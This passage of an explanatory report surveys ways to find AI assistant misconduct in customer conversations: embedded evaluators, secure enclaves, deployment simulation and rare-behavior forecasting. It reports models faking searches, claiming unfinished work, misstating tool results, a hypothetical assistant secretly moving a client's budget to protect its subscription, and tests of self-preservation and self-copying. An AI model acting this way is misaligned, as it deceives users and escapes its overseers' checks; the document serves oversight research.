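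Evaluators have gained more access than researchers have, though mostly to the companies' internal work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information on how they monitor AI inside the company. They also decided which confidential information METR could publish. Anthropic gave up most of that control in October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic can't block METR's publications. Anthropic can ask for removals only in a few categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

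Employee-level access doesn't automatically include customers' conversations, because most Anthropic employees can't read them. The METR team may well come across some customer data, since it is among the things Anthropic may ask METR to remove, but seeing some of it is much less than being able to search the traffic for an assistant that acted on its own behalf.

Under agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026, the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will begin with models in training and internal use. Apollo's six-person team has four months to test claims such as "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use". METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for misbehavior that the company's monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities there. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but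 argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

External evaluators have good reasons to begin inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise long before release, when a company uses a new model for its own work. All the well-documented incidents of 2026 happened in training or tests, which supports this argument. But Apollo also wants outsiders to check whether a company's monitors cover all of its deployments. For customer traffic, an evaluator could examine which conversations the classifier scans, how many it flags and what reviewers do with the flagged ones, all without opening any transcripts.

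Checking the reviewers' work also suits a small team better than reading the conversations itself. If METR's six people took on the 107 conversations a day from the earlier example, each would spend four and a half hours a day on them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that they will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but a few people can still find out whether anyone is looking at customer traffic and whether the escalation rules make sense.

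The evaluators' independence is less certain. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Yet it is paying Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, to serve as an embedded evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has written an open letter objecting to arrangements in which the evaluator has other significant business with the laboratory.

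Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A reviewer with that fear might not tell an evaluator about a disturbing transcript, and the evaluator would then learn of it only if it appeared in records the company had already agreed to share.

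## Secure enclaves and tests that avoid exposing user data

Targeted review protects customers only if the people with access follow the rules about what they may read. A secure enclave enforces some of those rules in hardware. It is an isolated part of a computer that runs approved code on data that even the machine's operator can't read. A company could use one to search every conversation for strange conduct by its assistant without letting any employee open a transcript. Other methods try to reproduce the conduct in tests, so that investigators don't need the customer's conversation.

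### How an enclave processes a conversation

Suppose the treasurer's conversation goes to an enclave for analysis. Her device encrypts the transcript before uploading it, so the company stores a file it can't open. The device also specifies which programs may receive the decryption key. When one of them starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its code, which would change if anyone altered a single line, and signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip maker built in. This step, called attestation, lets someone outside the machine check which code is running. If the fingerprint matches an approved program, the program receives the decryption key and reads the transcript. The processor keeps the enclave's memory encrypted, so the operator sees only scrambled data. The program then releases a result, and the approved code determines what that result may contain.

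*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses such a system to study Recorder, an AI app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones. The developers wanted to know what people record, such as notes to themselves or business meetings. Users who have turned on a data-sharing setting upload some of their transcripts in encrypted form. Inside the enclave, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, assigns each transcript to a category. The program counts the transcripts in each category, adds noise to satisfy differential privacy (ε = 1 in the published example), and releases only the noisy counts.

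*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the phone checks only the key-management service, which also runs in an enclave, instead of checking every program itself. The phone then attaches an access policy to its upload, listing the permitted programs and their privacy settings. The service's software and the policy must both appear in a public log, so Google can't show different versions to different phones. The service gives keys only to the listed programs, limits how often they can use an upload, and erases expired keys. The code is open source, so outsiders can rebuild it and compare fingerprints.

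The policy lets analysts change the question they put to the model, because the noise protects users whatever the question is. Lagzdin and Ramage point out that even a question designed to single out one user would reveal nothing about that user. But the noise would also hide a single "yes" to a question about self-serving acts. Google's slides for a USENIX conference in June 2026 contain an unintended example of this problem. They show transcripts sorted into reminders, business meetings and an "alien encounter", followed by a step that decides which categories to release. That step would presumably withhold the alien encounter.

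The enclave controls who can compute on the data, and the output rule determines whether the results can reveal a single episode. Google combined its enclave with a strict output rule, but the same hardware could run a program that releases one complete transcript.

### Pilots by other companies and evaluators

Most other AI enclaves serve different purposes, such as running language models to answer users' requests. Cheu and colleagues cite examples from Apple and Meta. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that Google introduced a similar service in November 2025. Google says in its technical brief that only the user can access the data. Such services protect users from the provider, but they also add to the traffic that the provider can't examine. Unless the approved code checks the assistant's conduct, only the user could discover it behaving strangely.

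Evaluators use enclaves to protect test questions and models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which outside organizations tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights or revealing their prompts to Google. PySyft, software made by the nonprofit OpenMined, handled the submission and approval of code and other material from each party (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). OpenMined ran an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI in 2024, using only public material such as the old model GPT-2.

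Two research designs would extend this work. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety tests in an enclave and publishes results that users can verify. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting outsiders analyze a model's internal signals, with controls on what leaves the enclave. It describes the hardware as ready for production, but the evaluation software still needs to be built and tested.

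None of these pilots searched customers' conversations for misconduct by the model. However, OpenMined's software shows that two organizations with conflicting interests can agree on what runs in an enclave, and a company would need a similar agreement before releasing a transcript.

### Three rules for what may leave

A company could keep the same enclave and change only the output rule. The choice of rule would greatly affect the treasurer and a novelist whose villain sounds like a scheming AI.

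| Output rule | One true case | One false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Only large groups | Nobody learns of it | Nobody learns of it, and the user loses no privacy |
| An alert without content | The company learns that a case may exist but can't investigate it | The company receives the same alert and can't tell that it is false |
| One transcript, after several parties agree | Investigators can read what happened, if the parties approve | The parties reject it, or strangers read a harmless conversation |

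The first rule covers both a minimum cluster size and Google's noisy counts.

An alert is useful only if false alarms are extremely rare. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations a day, two automated checks left about 7 true cases and 100 false alarms, so an alert that meant "at least one case today" would go off every day. For it not to go off on 95 percent of the days without a true case, the checks could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 195 million conversations. In the example they wrongly flag 1 in 100,000. Releasing the daily count would be more useful than an alert, since a rise from 107 to 150 after a model update would be hard to explain by chance, but one additional case would still go unnoticed.

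Alerts could also expose individuals if analysts were free to choose the question. An analyst could ask whether any conversation came from the treasurer of a particular charity and learn the answer from whether an alert appeared. The access policy would therefore have to fix the question in advance, a restriction Google's system doesn't need because it adds noise to its counts. If investigators later thought of a new kind of misconduct, they could search for it only in new uploads, because older ones would remain tied to the old policy. That would rule out the kind of retrospective search that uncovered the Medicare case.

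Under the third rule, the company could divide the decryption key among, say, five parties, including outside evaluators and a representative of users, so that any three could open a transcript together. Each party would first read a short description, written inside the enclave, that identified nobody. If each party independently approved 80 percent of true cases and 20 percent of false alarms (invented figures), the rule would release about 94 percent of the true cases and 6 percent of the false alarms, or nearly 7 true cases and 6 false alarms a day in the example. Requiring all five to agree would prevent almost every false release but also block two thirds of the true cases.

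The parties' mistakes wouldn't be independent, because everyone would read the same description. A description such as "The assistant moved money between two budget lines" might look trivial to all five. The company also shouldn't have a veto, since it has the strongest reason to keep an embarrassing transcript closed. Under this rule, as with targeted review, people end up reading a customer's conversation. The enclave prevents anyone from doing so alone, and the key service could log every release.

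Only the third rule lets an investigator find out what the assistant did and why. It does not give the released case differential privacy, because no reliable report of a single event can be differentially private.

### Weak points in the hardware and the approved code

Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge "known weaknesses" in current enclaves. Cheu and colleagues add that an operator may learn something from the length of encrypted files, a program's running time or its memory use. If a program ran a second, slower check on suspicious conversations, the operator might tell whose conversation had triggered it. The design by Cheu and colleagues also assumes that the chip maker and the company running the analysis don't work together to defeat it.

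Attestation shows which code ran, but not whether the data were genuine, so an attacker could plant conversations in an enclave as easily as in Clio. Google plans to offer a minimum group size as an option, but Cheu and colleagues warn that this option suits only customers who trust the operator, because fake uploads can make a group look larger than it is.

Fake data can expose someone even when the output seems harmless. Suppose a program limits each person's influence by using the 83rd percentile of the number of categories people belong to. An attacker wants to know whether Alice belongs only to "normal" or also to "embarrassing". He surrounds her upload with 82 fake ones that have one category and 17 that have two. The 83rd value is then 1 if Alice has one category and 2 if she has two, which reveals whether she belongs to "embarrassing". Google's program prevents this by also calculating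 the percentile with differential privacy.

The approved code is harder to trust when it includes a language model. Outsiders can read the rest of the program to check that it adds the promised noise, but they can't tell from a model's weights which kinds of misconduct it will overlook. A model as small as Gemma 3 4B can sort recordings by topic but would probably miss a subtle self-serving act. Google plans to support models with more than 20 billion parameters by adding graphics processors to the enclave. A company would probably prefer its best model as the judge, but if the weights were secret, outsiders could confirm only that the same model ran each time. They would need to test it on planted cases to learn how well it judged.

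### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Companies can also look for model misbehavior before any customer encounters it. OpenAI has a method for this called deployment simulation, and it called an early version "production evaluations". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take past ChatGPT conversations, automatically remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Other models search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior and count the known kinds. After release, the researchers check their forecasts by measuring the same behaviors in real traffic.

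The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers settled their forecasts for 20 behaviors before looking at the real results, although the model was already in use by then. Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behavior | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting something as true despite reasoning that it is not | 127.2 | 322.3 |
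| Claiming to have completed work that it had not done | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The fourth behavior, "calculator hacking", is the method's main discovery. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They established only after release that their automated search would have found it beforehand. It is a mild example of a goal-revealing episode, because no user asked the model to fake a search. But it was common enough that aggregated analysis could detect it if analysts asked the right question. At the rate measured for GPT-5.4, 250,000 replies would contain about 88 cases, more than the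 illustrative minimum of 50.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of 1.5 times across several releases, but the forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they expect to fix. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. It did better when a behavior's frequency had changed by at least half, which is when a company most needs a warning.

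Models rarely recognize the simulated conversations as tests, which is a particular strength of this method. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones and nearly all traditional tests. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would therefore have little reason to behave well in the simulations.

OpenAI says it can't use this method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search for new kinds of misbehavior would reliably detect a type once it had appeared 10 times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then expect to detect a new type only if it occurred in at least 1 in 35,000. The threshold of 10 reflects the sensitivity of the search, not a privacy rule, so a better search could lower it. Even with a better search, a failure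 that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Replaying also reduces the privacy problem without removing it. The new reply comes from a test, but the earlier messages are still a customer's, and automatically removing names may leave enough detail to identify someone.

### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

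A test with a few thousand prompts can't directly show how a model will behave in billions of conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from how close the model comes to misbehaving in the test. For each prompt x, they estimate the elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a reply to x shows the behavior. A prompt that gets only harmless replies in a small test may still have a p(x) of 1 in 10,000.

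They convert each probability into a score,

ψ(x) = −ln(−ln p(x)),

which rises as the behavior becomes more likely. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above t is roughly a straight line:

ln P(ψ > t) ≈ a · t + b,

where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, they set the share equal to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back into a probability:

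ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a, and pₙ = e^(−e^(−ψₙ)).

Suppose the fitted line gives a probability of one in a million for the riskiest of 100 prompts and one in a thousand for the riskiest of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then replaces the probability with its square root. The forecast is about 3 percent for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 18 percent for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer could anticipate the danger even though the test had produced no misbehavior.

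Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 prompts. For specific instructions on making dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true highest probability 72 percent of the time. Some errors were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

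They also tested power-seeking, self-preservation and a model's attempts to copy itself or important information elsewhere, which are closer to the treasurer's case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job. For example, a question might be whether to make changes that would temporarily shut the model down. When no prompt in the small test made the misaligned answer more likely than not, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average. Forecasts of how often a prompt would make the model choose the misaligned answer were typically off by a factor of 11. These results are encouraging, but they come from multiple-choice answers, which are very different from actions such as altering a budget.

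Later work makes it cheaper to estimate the probability for a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to create a version that misbehaves more often. They sample k replies from this version, q, and weight each by how likely the original model would have been to write it:

estimate = (1/k) · Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x),

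where h is 1 if reply yᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise. This requires 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and 500 replies are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The technique needs access to the model's internals and a known behavior to steer toward, so it can't search for an aim that nobody has thought of.

Testing a model with only one reply per request can also miss harmful behavior that repeated sampling finds. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when they sampled one reply to each. After 10,000 tries per request, it had answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once.

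### Conduct that depends on one user's circumstances

How well these methods would handle the treasurer's case depends on why the assistant moved the money. If it has a weak general tendency to protect its own subscription, engineers could invent 1,000 organizations that plan to cancel an AI service, give the assistant their budgets and measure how close it comes to interfering. Results from the riskiest cases might usefully forecast its behavior with millions of real budgets. Engineers could do this without the treasurer's transcript, but someone would have to think of the test.

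But perhaps the assistant acted only because of an oddly worded note in one cell of her spreadsheet. The invented budgets wouldn't contain that note, so every elicitation probability, and therefore the forecast, could be close to zero. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that a small test may miss the extremes. A trigger found in 1 in 10 million conversations has a 0.01 percent chance of appearing in a random test of 1,000. Even a close imitation of her spreadsheet might not reproduce the behavior, since Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

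Testers who replay real conversations don't have to imagine the note, but they would probably miss the treasurer's case too. OpenAI's study left out conversations with attached files because its software couldn't process them. It also left out business and API traffic, along with users who don't allow the company to use their data to improve its models. If her conversation did qualify, a sample of 700,000 from 140 million (an invented figure) would have a 1 in 200 chance of including it. If the new model moved the money in 1 of 50 attempts, replaying each sampled conversation once would have a 1 in 10,000 chance overall of finding the case. Replaying each one 100 times would raise the chance to about 1 in 230, but generating the replies would take 100 times as much computation.

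Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and online services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of past tool responses, its imitations were so realistic that a model trying to pick out the real session was right only about half the time. The researchers had chosen sessions for which they had the complete code, but a company would rarely have an equally complete record of a customer's computer.

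These tests are therefore most useful for tendencies that many situations can bring out. For a narrow trigger, a person or an automated system has to examine the original transcript. An investigator with the transcript could replace its details one at a time and rerun the assistant after each change to find which detail triggered the behavior. This could produce an invented budget that still causes the assistant to move money but is safe to show to other researchers.

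An enclave could in principle do this work automatically and release only the invented version, though nobody seems to have built such a system. The treasurer's board might still recognize the story, and the company would have to trust a model to remove every identifying detail, but far fewer people would read her real conversation. False alarms would also do less harm to privacy.

### Volunteered conversations and reports from users

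Researchers can read whole conversations if users agree to share them. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for explicit permission to publish anonymized transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so outsiders can use the transcripts for rough estimates of common misbehavior. The transcripts are much less suitable for finding rare conduct by agents, because they are old and people who know strangers will read their conversations may avoid confidential work.

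User reports can include recent and sensitive work, but only if the user notices a problem. An automated check could help by notifying the user instead of the company. If a program in an enclave detected a possible unrequested change by the assistant, it could send the treasurer a private message pointing to the line in her budget. She already has the conversation, so the message would reveal nothing to anyone else, and she could decide whether to report the change. In the earlier example, about 107 users a day would receive such a message, and roughly 100 of them would spend a few minutes on a false alarm. The company would have to be willing to tell customers that its product might have acted against them.
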